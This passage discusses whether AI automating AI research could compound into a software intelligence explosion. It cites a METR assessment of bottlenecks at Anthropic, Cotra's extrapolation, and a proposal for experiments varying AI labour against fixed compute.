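METR found no sign that algorithms, data or compute would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The data do not yet show whether it will compound. AI that takes over part of the work speeds up research whether r is 0.5 or 2, and the difference appears only later, when doublings get longer if r is 0.5 or keep getting shorter if r is 2.

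*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* concludes that targeted experiments are the best way to make progress on this question. For example, a company could give several teams the same number of chips but different amounts of AI labour, and compare how much each team improves a model. Repeating the test with more chips would show how much of the gain depends on the chips.
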